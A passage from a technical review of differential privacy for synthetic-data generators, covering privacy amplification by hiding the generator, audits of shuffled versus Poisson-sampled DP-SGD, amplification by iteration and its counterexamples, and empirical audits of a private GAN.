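The slack severely limits the multi-record theorem's practical use, as the 2026 paper shows in an appendix. Converting the theorem's result into an ordinary (ε, δ) guarantee makes the slack part of δ. With 10,000 training records and the customary δ of less than 1 in 10,000, the theorem would need a seed dimension far above 100 million, even to release one scalar record. The sharper theorem for a single scalar record needs a dimension on the order of 10,000. The multi-record theorem also gives no improvement when Δ is small compared with the slack, so it doesn't help models that are already very private.

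Refining this proof would not extend it to large releases, so a bound for them needed another method. Pierquin and colleagues cite a theorem by Li and Woodruff showing that a product of two Gaussian matrices stops resembling a Gaussian matrix when d is too small for the number of records.

### Unlimited records reveal only the Gram matrix

The method in the 2026 paper starts from what an attacker could learn from infinitely many records. Once V is fixed, every record is a draw from a Gaussian with mean zero and covariance VᵀV. This k × k matrix, called the Gram matrix, contains the squared lengths of V's columns and their inner products. The attacker can work out the Gram matrix exactly but can learn nothing more from the records, because anyone who has the matrix can generate unlimited further records without knowing V.

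Many generators share the same Gram matrix. With d = 2 and k = 1, the generators (3, 4), (5, 0) and (0, −5) all have a Gram matrix of 25, and all produce records with a standard deviation of 5. The attacker learns the length of V but not its direction. In general, rotating the columns of V together leaves the Gram matrix unchanged. With d = 128 and k = 3, V has 384 entries, while the Gram matrix has only six distinct entries.

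Pierquin and colleagues proved that for any number of records

D_α(ZV, ZW) ≤ D_α(VᵀV, WᵀW) ≤ D_α(V, W),

where Z holds the hidden seeds, one per row. Both steps are applications of post-processing: the records can be computed from the Gram matrix and fresh randomness, and the Gram matrix can be computed from the model. As the number of records grows, the leakage on the left approaches the quantity in the middle. For scalar records and large d, they proved that the remaining difference shrinks at least as fast as 1/n_syn.

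Any privacy gain under unlimited release therefore comes from the second inequality, and the size of the gain depends on how the two datasets differ. If v and w have the same length and k = 1, the lengths of V and W have identical distributions, since the noise is the same in every direction. Even infinitely many records would then not help the attacker, although the models themselves could be easy to tell apart. If v and w point the same way but differ in length, the attacker can detect the difference to some degree.

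### How much leakage remains

The scalar case can be worked out by hand. Let v have length t. The squared length of V has mean t² + d and variance 4t² + 2d. Lengthening v by a small amount Δ raises the mean by about 2tΔ. Dividing the square of this rise by the variance gives the strength of the attacker's signal:

4t²Δ² / (4t² + 2d) = Δ² · 2t² / (2t² + d).

If the model were visible, the signal would be Δ². Hiding it leaves a fraction 2t²/(2t² + d) of that signal. The d in the denominator comes from noise that changes the length of V regardless of which dataset the curator used.

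Pierquin and colleagues made this rigorous with Fisher information, a measure of how quickly a distribution changes when its parameter moves. For a small shift Δ, the Rényi divergence is approximately α/2 times the Fisher information times Δ². The noisy model has a Fisher information of 1. For the Gram matrix, they proved an upper bound that holds for records of any dimension k, and it leads to an amplification factor of

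η ≤ 2R² / (2R² + d − 1) + a term that vanishes as Δ goes to zero,

where R is the larger of ‖v‖ and ‖w‖ in units of the noise. An earlier lower bound for scalar records, by Idier and Collewet, has the same form with d in place of d − 1, so the result is close to exact when v and w differ only in length.

The table gives the factor for scalar records with d = 128. It also gives the corresponding figure for a single record, from the Gaussian approximation, and the share of a record's variance that comes from the trained parameters. The rest of the variance comes from the privacy noise.

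| R | Share of variance from training | Leakage from one record (approximate) | Leakage from unlimited records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 0.0001 | 0.016 |
| 3 | 6.6% | 0.001 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 44% | 0.004 | 0.61 |
| 34 | 90% | 0.001 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 99% | 0.0002 | 0.99 |

*Leakage is a fraction of the model's Rényi divergence, for small Δ.*

The amplification is largest for generators that have learned very little. At R = 1, releasing unlimited synthetic records leaks less than 2 percent as much as releasing the model, but more than 99 percent of each record's variance is privacy noise, so the records would be almost useless. When the trained parameters account for 90 percent of the variance, releasing unlimited records leaks only about 5 percent less than releasing the model.

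More training data can make this worse. In ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on large parameters), the distance between v and w before scaling is inversely proportional to the number of training records. With more records, a curator can therefore add less noise and keep the same mu, but the parameters become larger relative to the noise. R then grows in proportion to the number of records, and d would have to grow with the square of that number to keep the factor constant. If the curator instead keeps the noise fixed and accepts a smaller mu for the model, R stays about the same and the synthetic records keep their amplification, but they are as noisy as before.

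### Why the parameters need a bound

The Gram matrix reduction does not limit R, and without a limit the worst-case gain disappears. Suppose d = 128 and changing the dataset increases the length of v from 1 to 2. The squared length of V then rises by 3 on average, with a standard deviation of about 16, so the attacker can hardly notice the change. If the length of v instead grows from 100 to 101, the squared length of V rises by 201 on average, with a standard deviation of about 201. The attacker then sees a shift of one standard deviation, the same as an attacker who sees the model.

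Pierquin and colleagues proved that, for a fixed Δ and arbitrarily large parameters, the worst-case leakage from unlimited records equals the leakage from the model. Noise perpendicular to a very long vector barely changes its length, so the length reveals movement along the vector almost exactly.

A privacy guarantee therefore needs an upper bound on R that holds for all datasets. The curator cannot get this bound by measuring a trained model's length, because that length depends on the private data. In ridge regression, the penalty provides a bound automatically. In other methods, the curator can enforce one by shrinking any parameter matrix that exceeds it, and some private GANs already clip their weights. Pierquin and colleagues consider the condition mild for these reasons. The bound is easy to impose, but the table shows that it must also be low, or d very large, for the guarantee to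 improve much.

For a single record, the approximate leakage in the table rises and then falls as R grows, so large parameters do not cause the same problem. Changing a length from 100 to 101 barely alters the relative spread of one record, and an attacker needs many records to estimate the spread precisely enough to detect the change.

### A bound that holds for larger differences

The factor 2R²/(2R² + d − 1) is exact only in the limit of small Δ. Since Δ is the model's mu in these units, a curator with a mu of 0.5 or 1 needs a bound without a vanishing error term. Pierquin and colleagues provide one:

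D_α(VᵀV, WᵀW) ≤ 1/(α − 1) · log[ 1 + 2α · √(2R²/(2R² + d − 1)) · (e^(cΔ²/2) − 1)/(cΔ) ], where c = (α − 1)(2α − 1).

The proof adds up how much the divergence can grow at each point along a gradual path from w to v. The Fisher information limits this growth, and the post-processing bound limits the size of the likelihood ratios along the path.

With α = 2, R = 1 and d = 128, the bound at Δ = 1 is 0.46, compared with 1 from post-processing. This reduction of more than half is proven for any number of synthetic records, but the bound is still about thirty times the 0.016 suggested by the small-Δ formula. Below a Δ of about 0.25, the bound is worse than the one from post-processing and therefore useless. Above that, it is better up to Δ = 2, the largest possible distance between two matrices of length at most 1, where it is 3.5 compared with 4.

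The improvement disappears quickly as the parameters grow. For the same α and d, the bound is no better than post-processing at any Δ once R exceeds about 3.3. With scalar records, the trained parameters would then account for less than 8 percent of the variance. At R = 10 and Δ = 1, the bound is 1.5, which is weaker than the model's own guarantee of 1.

Much of this weakness comes from the proof technique. The bound contains the square root of the Fisher information, while the small-Δ formula contains the Fisher information itself, so the proven bound on leakage falls as 1/√d, although the authors suspect that the true rate is 1/d. The technique is loose even when applied to the noisy model itself, where nothing is hidden. At α = 2 and Δ = 1, it gives 1.7, while the exact divergence is 1.

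Numerical estimates support the more optimistic formula. Pierquin and colleagues trained a small neural network to estimate the Rényi divergence from samples. For scalar records and Δ below 1, the estimates agreed closely with the small-Δ theory. In a separate test with d at most 10, leakage rose with the number of records and soon levelled off below the post-processing bound. The method searches for the function that best separates the two distributions, and an imperfect search underestimates the divergence. The estimates are therefore good evidence about the shape of the curve, but not a proof.

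### From the linear generator to neural networks

The proofs rest on assumptions that differ considerably from how curators train generators in practice. They require a linear generator, Gaussian seeds that stay secret and parameters below a known bound. They also assume that the curator adds Gaussian noise once, after training. DP-SGD adds noise at every step, which affects the gradients of later steps, and a neural network's final parameters do not have a simple Gaussian distribution.

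The Gram matrix reduction works for any distribution of V, provided the generator is linear and the seeds are Gaussian, but the Fisher information bound depends on the form of the noise. Pierquin and colleagues point out that noisy gradient descent on linear regression converges to a Gaussian distribution over matrices, which makes it a natural next case.

They also suggest several ways to extend the analysis to more complex generators. The simplest case is a deep linear network, which multiplies the seed by several matrices in turn. The product of these matrices is a single matrix, so even unlimited records reveal no more than its Gram matrix. Bounding the leakage from that Gram matrix would still take new work, because a product of noisy matrices has a more complicated distribution than a single noisy matrix.

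The linear result also extends to a nonlinear network if private training changes only the first layer, which receives the seed, and the later layers are trained on public data. These layers only post-process the first layer's output, so the first layer's guarantee covers the whole network. This guarantee would be strict, but the curator would have to privatise the first layer by output perturbation and keep its parameters small.

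The most ambitious proposal, by Pierquin and colleagues, approximates a nonlinear generator by a linear one. For each setting of the parameters, they take the matrix B that best predicts the generator's output from the seed. For the smooth networks they consider, B is the average slope of the output with respect to the seed. The approximation is good when the slope changes little over the range of likely seeds, for example because the seeds have small variance. If the generator were linear, even an unlimited number of records would reveal only BᵀB, and the earlier argument would apply.

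They bound the approximation error for a two-layer network in Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the outputs have to move to turn one distribution into the other. But a small Wasserstein distance does not imply privacy. Two generators could produce the same records except that one always rounds to an even final decimal and the other to an odd one. Their outputs would be extremely close in Wasserstein distance, yet a single record would be enough to tell them apart. A privacy guarantee would require a similar bound in Rényi divergence, which they leave to future work.

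Another difficulty is that the error bound is an average per record, so an attacker with a very large file can detect small departures from linearity that would be invisible in any one record. A nonlinear generator can produce skewed or clustered outputs, which may reveal parameters that the Gram matrix hides.

### A broader analysis without a formal guarantee

*Quantifying observable privacy in differentially private generative models under black-box access* (Ge, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers the neural generators that the linear theory leaves out. It addresses DP-SGD directly and examines how well an attacker can distinguish neighbouring datasets through a fixed interface that returns only synthetic records.

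Ge and colleagues analyze training and sampling separately. For training, they measure how much one record changes the function that the generator computes, instead of how far it moves the parameters. Two networks with very different parameters can produce nearly the same outputs, so the distance between parameters may overstate what an attacker can see. They measure the change in the function with loss-path kernels, which compare records through their effects on the loss over the course of training. For sampling, they argue that a high-dimensional seed makes the attacker's observations approximately Gaussian, much as in the linear case. Combining the two analyses gives a single effective signal strength, which plays a role similar to that of mu, with an allowance for the approximation error.

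The resulting curves predict that black-box leakage falls as the training set and the effective seed dimension grow, and that it rises sublinearly with the number of releases. Ge and colleagues report that simulations and actual attacks followed these trends. They propose the method for auditing a generator after training and state that it does not change the generator's DP guarantee. A curator whose generator has an epsilon of 4 could use the analysis to explain why attacks on its records do poorly, but would still have to report an epsilon of 4.

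The work of Ge and colleagues therefore complements the linear theory of Pierquin and colleagues, which can lower the formal bound, but only for a generator that hardly anyone would use. Ge and colleagues cover realistic generators by restricting what the attacker can observe and accepting approximations. Both groups agree on the role of the seed dimension, which is encouraging, though they rely on some form of the same Gaussian reasoning, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent findings would be.

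### Does unlimited release remove the benefit?

The two papers by Pierquin and colleagues disagree on whether amplification persists when many records are released. The 2025 paper treats amplification as a benefit of releasing few records and relies on the post-processing guarantee for large releases. The intuition is that an attacker with enough data can average away the randomness of the seeds and recover the generator. The 2026 paper explicitly rejects that intuition, because averaging the outputs of a linear generator with bounded parameters recovers only the Gram matrix.

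The earlier paper *On the Privacy Properties of GAN-generated Samples* (2022) found that GANs trained without any privacy protection have some inherent robustness to black-box membership inference, even when the attacker can draw infinitely many samples. But it concluded that meaningful differential privacy requires additional techniques such as DP-SGD. The robustness it found applies to training records drawn at random from a population, not to the worst case that DP covers.

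Infinitely many records completely reveal the distribution of the generator's output. Whether this removes the benefit of hiding the generator depends on how much of the private information in the parameters that distribution exposes. A small change to the linear generator can change the answer. Suppose the curator adds a trained constant b to every record, so that a record is zV + b, and protects b with the same noise as the other parameters. Neural networks normally contain such constants, and a generator needs some way to reproduce nonzero averages.

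When two datasets differ only in their effect on the generator's constant term b, with scalar records, d = 128 and R = 1, one record leaks less than 1 percent as much as the model, because the variation from the seed is much larger than the change in b. But the average of many records converges to b. The leakage reaches about half of the model's after 129 records and 89 percent after a thousand, and with unlimited records it equals the model's. The older intuition is therefore correct for this pair, however small the parameters are. The 2026 theorem avoids this problem because its generator has no constant term and its seeds have mean zero, so the average of its records carries no information about the training data.

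## Audits of the amplification claimed inside training

Every bound in the previous section starts from the privacy loss of the generator, so it holds only if the accounting for training is correct. For DP-SGD, that accounting normally includes amplification by subsampling, and several research groups have tried to add amplification by iteration. The studies that test these two claims concern DP-SGD in general, and most of their experiments use classifiers or simple noisy sums. The results also apply to deep generative models because these models use the same training step and because their losses, like those of deep classifiers, are non-convex, meaning that the loss surface has many separate valleys instead of one.

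### The gain from random batches

Suppose that one training step is (ε, δ)-DP for the records in its batch, and that each record enters the batch with probability q. Against an attacker who does not know which records were in the batch, the step satisfies DP with

ε′ = ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1)) and δ′ = qδ.

When delta is zero, ε′ follows from two cases. With probability 1 − q, the record is absent, and the output has the same distribution as if the record did not exist. With probability q, the record is present, and any given output is at most e^ε times as likely as it would be without the record. Averaged over both cases, the output is at most 1 − q + q·e^ε times as likely, and ε′ is the logarithm of that number.

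With q = 0.01 and ε = 1, the ratio is at most 1.0172, so ε′ is about 0.017, almost 60 times smaller than ε. With the same q and ε = 10, ε′ is 5.4, about half of ε. Random batches therefore help most when each step is already fairly private, and a developer who reduces the noise loses much of the gain.

Numerical accountants are more precise than this formula, but they also usually assume Poisson sampling, because independent draws let them analyse each step separately. Most training code instead shuffles the dataset, splits it into equal-sized batches and processes them in order, so each record appears in exactly one batch per epoch, or full pass through the data.

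Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024), in *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?*, explain why developers prefer shuffling. Poisson sampling fetches records from random places in the dataset, which is slow when the data do not fit in memory, and it produces batches of varying size, which much deep learning software handles badly. In the original 2016 DP-SGD paper, Abadi and colleagues acknowledged that they shuffled for efficiency but assumed independent draws to simplify the analysis. Many developers have since shuffled too, while reporting the epsilon calculated for Poisson sampling. Opacus, a PyTorch library for private training, is an exception because it offers real Poisson sampling. In August 2026, Modi and colleagues noted that many large implementations still shuffle.

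### Why equal batches leak more

Shuffling also hides which batch contains a record, but it does not offer the same protection, as a small example shows. The example uses a variant of the add-or-remove definition in which a blank record whose gradient is zero replaces the removed one, so that both datasets have the same size.

In a small example, six records are split at random into three batches of two, and each record's gradient is a single number. Five records have a gradient of −1. The sixth is either the target, with a gradient of +1, or a blank. Before noise, the batch sums are −2, −2 and 0 in some order if the target is present, and −2, −2 and −1 if it is not. One batch stands out in both cases because the other two contain only −1s. The five other records therefore help the attacker find the batch with the target or blank, and the attacker then only has to judge how far its sum is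 from −2. Under Poisson sampling, the other records enter batches independently of the target, so even an attacker who knew exactly where they were would learn nothing about where the target was.

Chua and colleagues used datasets of this kind to prove lower bounds on the leakage of shuffled training. For one epoch of 10,000 steps with σ = 0.5 and a delta of 10⁻⁶, Poisson sampling has an epsilon below 1.96. Shuffling has an epsilon above 10.994, and processing the data in a fixed order gives 10.997, so shuffling gains almost nothing in this setting. With σ = 1.3, the Poisson epsilon is below 0.031 and the shuffled one is above 0.26. At very large values of epsilon, Poisson sampling can need a larger delta than shuffling, because it occasionally uses the same record many times. Chua, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable DP-SGD*, later found substantial gaps between the two methods over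 several epochs as well.

### An audit of published training settings

These lower bounds did not show whether the problem affected models trained in practice. In *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024) took 101 combinations of noise, batch count and epochs from two influential papers, one on private image classifiers and one on private language models. The image paper stated that its models used shuffling but reported Poisson guarantees. The language-model paper did not mention shuffling, but its code used PyTorch's default data loader, which shuffles.

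For each combination, Annamalai and colleagues simulated the noisy batch sums ten million times. Their attacker sets all the gradients, as in the six-record example, and knows neither the order of the records nor the noise. To decide whether the target was present, the attacker calculates the probability of the observed sums for each batch that could contain it, adds these probabilities, and compares the total with the corresponding total for the blank. The ratio of the two totals is a likelihood ratio, which gives the best possible test for the chosen pair of datasets.

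Measured leakage clearly exceeded the claimed epsilon in about two-thirds of the settings. The table shows the largest gap for five of the datasets.

| Dataset | Noise multiplier σ | Epochs | Claimed epsilon | Measured epsilon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 3.00 | 168 | 6.24 | 6.39 |
| Places-365 (images) | 1.00 | 509 | 7.53 | 13.54 |
| QNLI (text) | 0.87 | 30 | 3.00 | 10.60 |
| Persona-Chat (dialogues) | 0.82 | 30 | 2.99 | 11.08 |
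| MNLI (text) | 0.73 | 50 | 3.00 | 12.73 |

The largest gap is a factor of 4.25, for a language model trained with little noise. These figures may be too low, because ten million runs cannot certify an epsilon above about 14 or 15, however good the attack, and the result for Places-365 is close to that limit.

The measurements disprove the claimed guarantees, but the attacker chose every gradient, so the published models may leak less than this about real people. Annamalai and colleagues therefore also audited small networks trained on real data. For an image classifier with a claimed epsilon of 1, an attacker who could insert the target's gradient and one other gradient per batch measured an epsilon of 3.46 with batches of 100 and 0.96 with batches of 1,000. Annamalai and colleagues attribute the drop at least partly to interference from the other records' gradients, which weakens the attack.

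The stronger attacker showed that the guarantee was false, but an attacker who could insert only the target's gradient measured less than the claimed epsilon in every setting tested. Amplification would look the same, with a measured value below the guarantee of 1. An audit that finds less leakage than the claimed epsilon therefore cannot confirm that the claim is correct.

Some code does not shuffle records properly. If a dataset is too large to shuffle at once, the software may shuffle it in sections. For a claimed epsilon of 0.1, Annamalai and colleagues measured 0.09 with full shuffling of 10,000 records and 0.29 when the code shuffled only 1,000 at a time. Other programs form the batches first and then shuffle their order, so the same records always stay together. This raised the measured epsilon to 1.00. Annamalai and colleagues found this practice in 290 public code files, about 2.6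 percent of those they counted, although the files were for training without DP.

### Samplers that match their accounting

Developers can keep the Poisson epsilon by actually using Poisson sampling. Chua, Kumar and colleagues did this at scale by preparing the batches with massively parallel computation. Because some software needs a fixed batch size, they filled smaller batches with zero-weight records and dropped random records from larger ones. Dropping records slightly weakens the guarantee, and the accounting has to include this. *Counting on Dummies* (2026) extends the analysis to truncated batches and to attackers who can observe how many records a batch contains.

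Another option is to change the shuffling. *Balls-and-Bins Sampling for DP-SGD* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) proposes assigning each record to one random batch per epoch, independently of the others. Batch sizes then vary, so an attacker can no longer work out where the target is from the positions of the other records. In the six-record example, an attacker who knew the positions of the other five would look for one batch whose sum was too high by 1, and there would be no such batch if a blank replaced the target. Existing shuffling code needs little change because it can keep its shuffled order and draw the batch sizes at random.

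Chua and colleagues proved that balls-and-bins sampling never leaks more than shuffling. Neither balls-and-bins nor Poisson sampling is more private at every epsilon, but in the practical settings they tested, balls-and-bins had a similar or better guarantee. On two large advertising datasets, models trained with the three samplers performed about equally well at practical noise levels. The main drawback was that the privacy accounting relied on random simulation, so its upper bound held only with high probability.

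Newer work has largely removed this drawback. Balls-and-bins sampling is a special case of random allocation, in which each record is used in exactly k randomly chosen steps out of t. Feldman and Shenfeld proved in 2025 that, with Gaussian noise, random allocation leaks no more than Poisson sampling with a somewhat higher sampling rate, apart from small additions to delta. *PREAMBLE* (2025) uses this result. Their 2026 method gives bounds that almost exactly match the simulations, according to *Sampling-Free Privacy Accounting for Matrix Mechanisms under Random Allocation* (2026).

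Fixing the number of times a record is used can even improve on Poisson sampling. If a record is to be used in 4 of 10 steps on average, Poisson sampling uses it at least seven times in about 5 percent of runs, and those runs reveal more about it. Random allocation uses it in exactly four steps, chosen at random. *Leveraging Randomness in Model and Data Partitioning for Privacy Amplification* (2025) found that, in this example, random allocation gives much better Rényi guarantees at high orders, which are sensitive to the rare runs with many uses.

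No choice of sampler can make up for very low noise. Ertan and van Dijk (2026) proved in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* that shuffled training over one epoch of M batches needs a noise multiplier of at least 1/√(2 ln M) for meaningful privacy. For 10,000 batches, the threshold is 0.23. Below it, a worst-case attacker can keep both the false positive and false negative rates at or below about 27 percent. The threshold is the same for balls-and-bins sampling, and the same up to a constant factor for Poisson sampling.

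*Trade-off Functions for DP-SGD with Subsampling based on Random Allocation* (2026), by the same authors, proves a positive result for random allocation. With σ = 1, about 11.4 million records and batches of ten, an attacker's two error rates after one epoch must add up to at least 0.99, where guessing gives 1. This bound comes from a simple formula that overstates the leakage by a factor of about 20 at that noise level, so numerical accounting would give the same guarantee for far smaller datasets. The proof does not carry over to ordinary shuffling, and the paper gives a counterexample to the proof's main step in that case.

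### Hiding the intermediate states when the loss is convex

The accounting for all these samplers still assumes that the attacker sees the model after every step. Feldman, Mironov and colleagues (2018) proved in *Privacy Amplification by Iteration* that hiding the intermediate models strengthens the guarantee for certain convex problems.

Suppose that training uses a record once, which shifts the parameters by a distance Δ, and that each step adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the parameters (σ here includes the learning rate). If later steps never push two nearby models further apart, the shift stays at most Δ while the noise accumulates. Counting the record's own step, r noisy steps have a combined variance of rσ². The Rényi divergence between the final models is then at most

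αΔ²/(2rσ²),

which corresponds to a mu of Δ/(σ√r). A record used 100 steps before the end has a mu ten times smaller than a record used in the last step, which gains nothing. The attacker may even know when each record was used, so this gain does not depend on secret batches.

Nearby models never move apart if the learning rate is small enough and the loss is convex and smooth, meaning that its slope changes at a rate below a known limit. If the loss also curves upward everywhere by at least a fixed amount, each step pulls nearby models closer together. *Privacy Amplification by Mixing and Diffusion Mechanisms* (2019) proved that the trace of an early record then fades exponentially.

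Later work extended the result to repeated passes over the data. In convex problems where training keeps the parameters within a bounded set, the upper bound on privacy loss rises at first and then levels off, even as training continues. *Privacy of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2022) established this for random batches.

The privacy gain applies to the final parameters but not necessarily to their average over training, which developers sometimes release because it is more stable. *Private Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2020) gives a counterexample. If every step after the first few resets the parameters to zero before adding noise, the final model contains no trace of the early data. The average still includes the early models, and the later steps add comparatively little noise to it.

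### A loss that stores every step

Non-convex losses do not satisfy the condition. Training can move two models on either side of a ridge in the loss toward different minima, so a small initial difference between them can grow instead of being hidden by the noise. The proof therefore does not apply, but this does not show that the final model leaks more. *It's Our Loss* (Annamalai, 2024) settled the worst case by constructing a loss for which the final model leaks as much as all the intermediate models together.

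An attacker who sees every step calculates a log-likelihood ratio for each one, which measures the strength of the evidence in the noisy gradient that the target record is present. The best attack adds up these ratios. With Annamalai's loss, training itself computes this sum in the model's single parameter. The parameter's higher digits store the running total, and its lower digits contain the latest noisy observation.

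Suppose that σ = 1, the sampling rate is 0.1 and the parameter is now 341.7. Rounded to the nearest ten, it gives 340, which represents a total of 0.34 so far. The remainder, 1.7, is the latest observation. Its log-likelihood ratio is

ln(0.1 · e^((2 · 1.7 − 1)/2) + 0.9) ≈ 0.209,

which the loss rounds up to 0.21 and stores as 210. The next update adds 210 and removes the old observation of 1.7. The parameter becomes 550 plus a new noisy observation, and the process repeats. At the end, the attacker reads off the total and adds the evidence from the last observation.

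Clipping does not prevent this. It limits each record's gradient to a length of 1, but the gradients in a batch can add up to a larger change. A change of 208.3 needs at least 209 records that each contribute almost 1. Real noise rarely changes the higher digits, so the stored total remains intact.

Annamalai ran this training 5,000 times on each of two neighbouring datasets, one containing only zeros and the other the same zeros plus a 1. For guaranteed epsilons of 1, 2, 4 and 10, the epsilon measured from the final model matched the guarantee. These are point estimates without confidence limits, but the construction gives a reason to expect the match. Standard accounting covers every loss function, because clipping works the same way for all of them, so no proof that also covers every loss function can lower its epsilon just because the intermediate models stay hidden.

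Nobody would train a generator with this loss, and Annamalai leaves open whether ordinary losses, such as those of networks built from standard components, have some property that produces amplification.

### Large batches, small batches and repeated use

Cebere, Bellet and Papernot (2024), in *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model*, studied the same question with attackers who insert gradients chosen before training (gradient canaries) and see only the final model. The attackers know which records are in each batch, so the audits separate the effect of hiding the intermediate models from that of subsampling.

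When the target takes part in every step, hiding the intermediate models does not help. If its gradient always has length C and points along the same parameter, then after T steps it has moved that parameter by T·C, before scaling by the learning rate, and the accumulated noise has a standard deviation of √T·σC. The ratio is √T/σ, the same mu that full-batch accounting gives for an attacker who sees every intermediate model. Cebere and colleagues confirmed this on two image networks over 250 steps. The real records barely affected any single one of the many parameters, so the attacker could choose one at random. In a network with only 68 parameters, the attacker first had to simulate training to find a parameter that the real data barely changed.

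If a generator is trained on the full dataset at every step, as the small VAEs of Pierquin and colleagues are, its privacy accounting cannot include any gain from hidden intermediate states. A particular dataset may still leak less than the worst case.

When the attacker inserted the gradient only at every fifth or every 25th step, the measured epsilon fell below the guarantee, and the gap was larger for every 25th step. The steps in between add noise but no signal. If the inserted gradient does not change the other records' gradients, this divides mu by the square root of the interval, which is five for every 25th step.

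In the worst case, however, the other records' gradients do depend on the target's earlier effect on the parameter. Cebere and colleagues therefore designed a loss in which the target appears only in the first step and the other records then reinforce its effect. Their combined gradient always has the maximum size, B·C for a batch of B records, and its direction depends on whether the parameter is above or below C/2. The target's gradient in the first step makes the parameter more likely to be above C/2 when the later steps begin.

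The outcome depended on the batch size relative to the noise. With a large batch, the combined gradient outweighed the noise, so the final parameter still showed which side training had started on. The measured epsilon matched the guarantee, so there was no amplification. With a small batch, the noise could push the parameter across the threshold, making the starting side harder to infer. The measured epsilon then fell over the following steps but levelled off above zero, whereas with a convex loss it would keep falling towards zero.

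Cebere and colleagues point out that Annamalai's construction also assumes large batches, so the two studies agree where they overlap. The evidence for partial amplification in small batches is weaker than the evidence against it in large ones, because a different loss might preserve more of the target's influence. The experiments that showed partial amplification also used at most 16 records per batch, whereas DP-SGD usually works best with hundreds or thousands. Most private generators are therefore probably trained with batches large enough that hiding the intermediate models offers no general guarantee.

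Proofs of amplification for non-convex losses need additional restrictions. Cebere and colleagues describe a 2023 result by Asoodeh and Diaz that requires either bounded parameters or strong decay of the parameters towards zero, which they consider unrealistic for large networks. *An Improved Privacy and Utility Analysis of Differentially Private SGD* (2025) studies smooth losses on a bounded domain and cites another analysis that requires neither convexity nor smoothness. Such a result is compatible with the counterexamples only if it restricts the loss or the training in some other way. *Differential Privacy of Gradient Descent on Perturbed Objectives* (2026) still lists contractive updates or strong convexity as the requirements of the two main approaches.

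### What a reported epsilon can include

A developer can safely include amplification by subsampling in a generator's epsilon if the code samples batches the way the accountant assumes and the batch lists stay secret. The sampling can be either Poisson, with any truncation included in the accounting, or random allocation, with an accountant designed for it.

A developer who has already trained with shuffled batches can still report a valid guarantee by ignoring the shuffling. Each record appears once per epoch, so E epochs give a mu of √E/σ, and shuffling can only improve on that. For the MNLI model, this guarantee is much weaker than the claimed epsilon of 3. With 50 epochs and a noise multiplier of 0.73, mu is 9.7 and epsilon is about 87 at a delta of 10⁻⁵. The audit gives a lower bound of 12.7, so the true epsilon lies between 12.7 and 87.

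The reported epsilon of a neural generator should not include amplification by iteration, whichever sampler the code uses, unless the developer proves that the actual loss and training procedure meet the conditions of one of the theorems. Deep generators do not normally meet the convexity conditions of the established theorems.

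## Audits of a private GAN as the attacker's access grows

In *What do you want from theory alone?*, Annamalai and colleagues audited a GAN with a guaranteed epsilon of 4. They measured an empirical epsilon of about 0 from its synthetic records and 2.88 when the attacker could insert gradients during training. The measurement from synthetic records prompted Pierquin and colleagues to study synthetic data release, and in 2026 they described such results as "hinting at a possible privacy amplification effect". But Annamalai and colleagues suspected that existing attacks on synthetic data were too weak to find the leakage.

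### Six generators of tables

The audit covered three methods that did well in a 2018 competition for private synthetic data, run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST):

- PrivBayes estimates how the columns of a table depend on one another and adds Laplace noise to the estimated probabilities.
- MST counts how often values occur, singly and in pairs of columns, adds Gaussian noise to the counts and generates records that match them.
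- DPWGAN is a GAN that clips and adds noise to the discriminator's gradients, as DP-SGD does, but updates the parameters with a different optimiser, RMSProp.

Annamalai and colleagues tested two independent implementations of each method. For DPWGAN, these were DPWGAN (NIST), which is the code submitted to the competition, and a version in the synthcity software library.

The ordinary datasets contained 1,000 records from a US census table or from a log of calls to the San Francisco fire department. To choose the target, the auditors shortlisted 100 vulnerable records, ran a small attack 64 times on each and kept the record with the highest AUC.

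The worst-case datasets were tiny, usually with two records besides the target, and some had only three columns. In other designs, the attacker had to distinguish a dataset containing the target once from one containing it twice. The worst design varied by generator. For PrivBayes (Hazy), one implementation of PrivBayes, repeating the target raised the estimate based on synthetic records from 1.38 to 2.64.

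The auditors measured the error rates on 2,000 of the 10,000 models in each experiment, with 95 percent confidence. They used the Gaussian formula for MST and DPWGAN, and the general formula for PrivBayes because it adds Laplace noise instead of Gaussian noise.

### From synthetic records to gradients

Companies and software libraries often check privacy by measuring the distance from the target to the closest synthetic record, but an attack based on this distance misses a lot of leakage. For example, a generator might produce 150 exact copies of the target when trained with it and 100 when trained without it. The closest distance is zero in both cases, so an attacker can't use it to tell whether the target was in the training data.

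The query-based attack would detect the difference. It counts how many synthetic records match the target on various combinations of columns. A random forest (a classifier made of many decision trees), trained on the shadow models' counts, then computes the score from these counts.

An attacker who also has the trained GAN can use its discriminator. If the discriminator has overfitted, it scores its training records as more realistic than other records. The LOGAN attack uses the discriminator's score for the target record and needs no shadow models.

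The strongest attacker replaces the target's gradient with a canary that is zero for every discriminator parameter except one, and does this whenever the target is in the batch. After each noisy step, the attacker measures how far the parameters moved in the canary's direction and adds the result to a running total. A high total suggests that the target was in the training data. This attacker has nearly all the access that the privacy accounting assumes, although RMSProp rescales each update and makes the signal somewhat harder to read.

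### The estimates for DPWGAN

Both attacks on the synthetic records of DPWGAN (NIST) gave an empirical epsilon of about 0 on ordinary data, whether the guaranteed epsilon was 1 or 4. With a guarantee of 4, the query-based attack also gave about 0 on every worst-case dataset. The discriminator attack's empirical epsilon remained far from the guarantee even on worst-case data, and only the gradient canaries came close to it.

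The number of models limits the epsilon that the canary audits can certify. If DPWGAN behaved exactly like a Gaussian mechanism with a delta of 10⁻⁵, even the best possible attack on 1,000 models per side would certify less than the true epsilon. The last column of the table gives the bound such an attack would typically reach.

| Guaranteed epsilon | Measured with gradient canaries | Typical bound from a perfect attack |
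|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1.29 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 2.88 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 8.31 | 8.8 |

The measured values are close to the best possible for an audit of this size, and the small differences could come from chance and the approximation. The guarantee for the discriminator therefore appears nearly tight when the attacker sees and influences every step.

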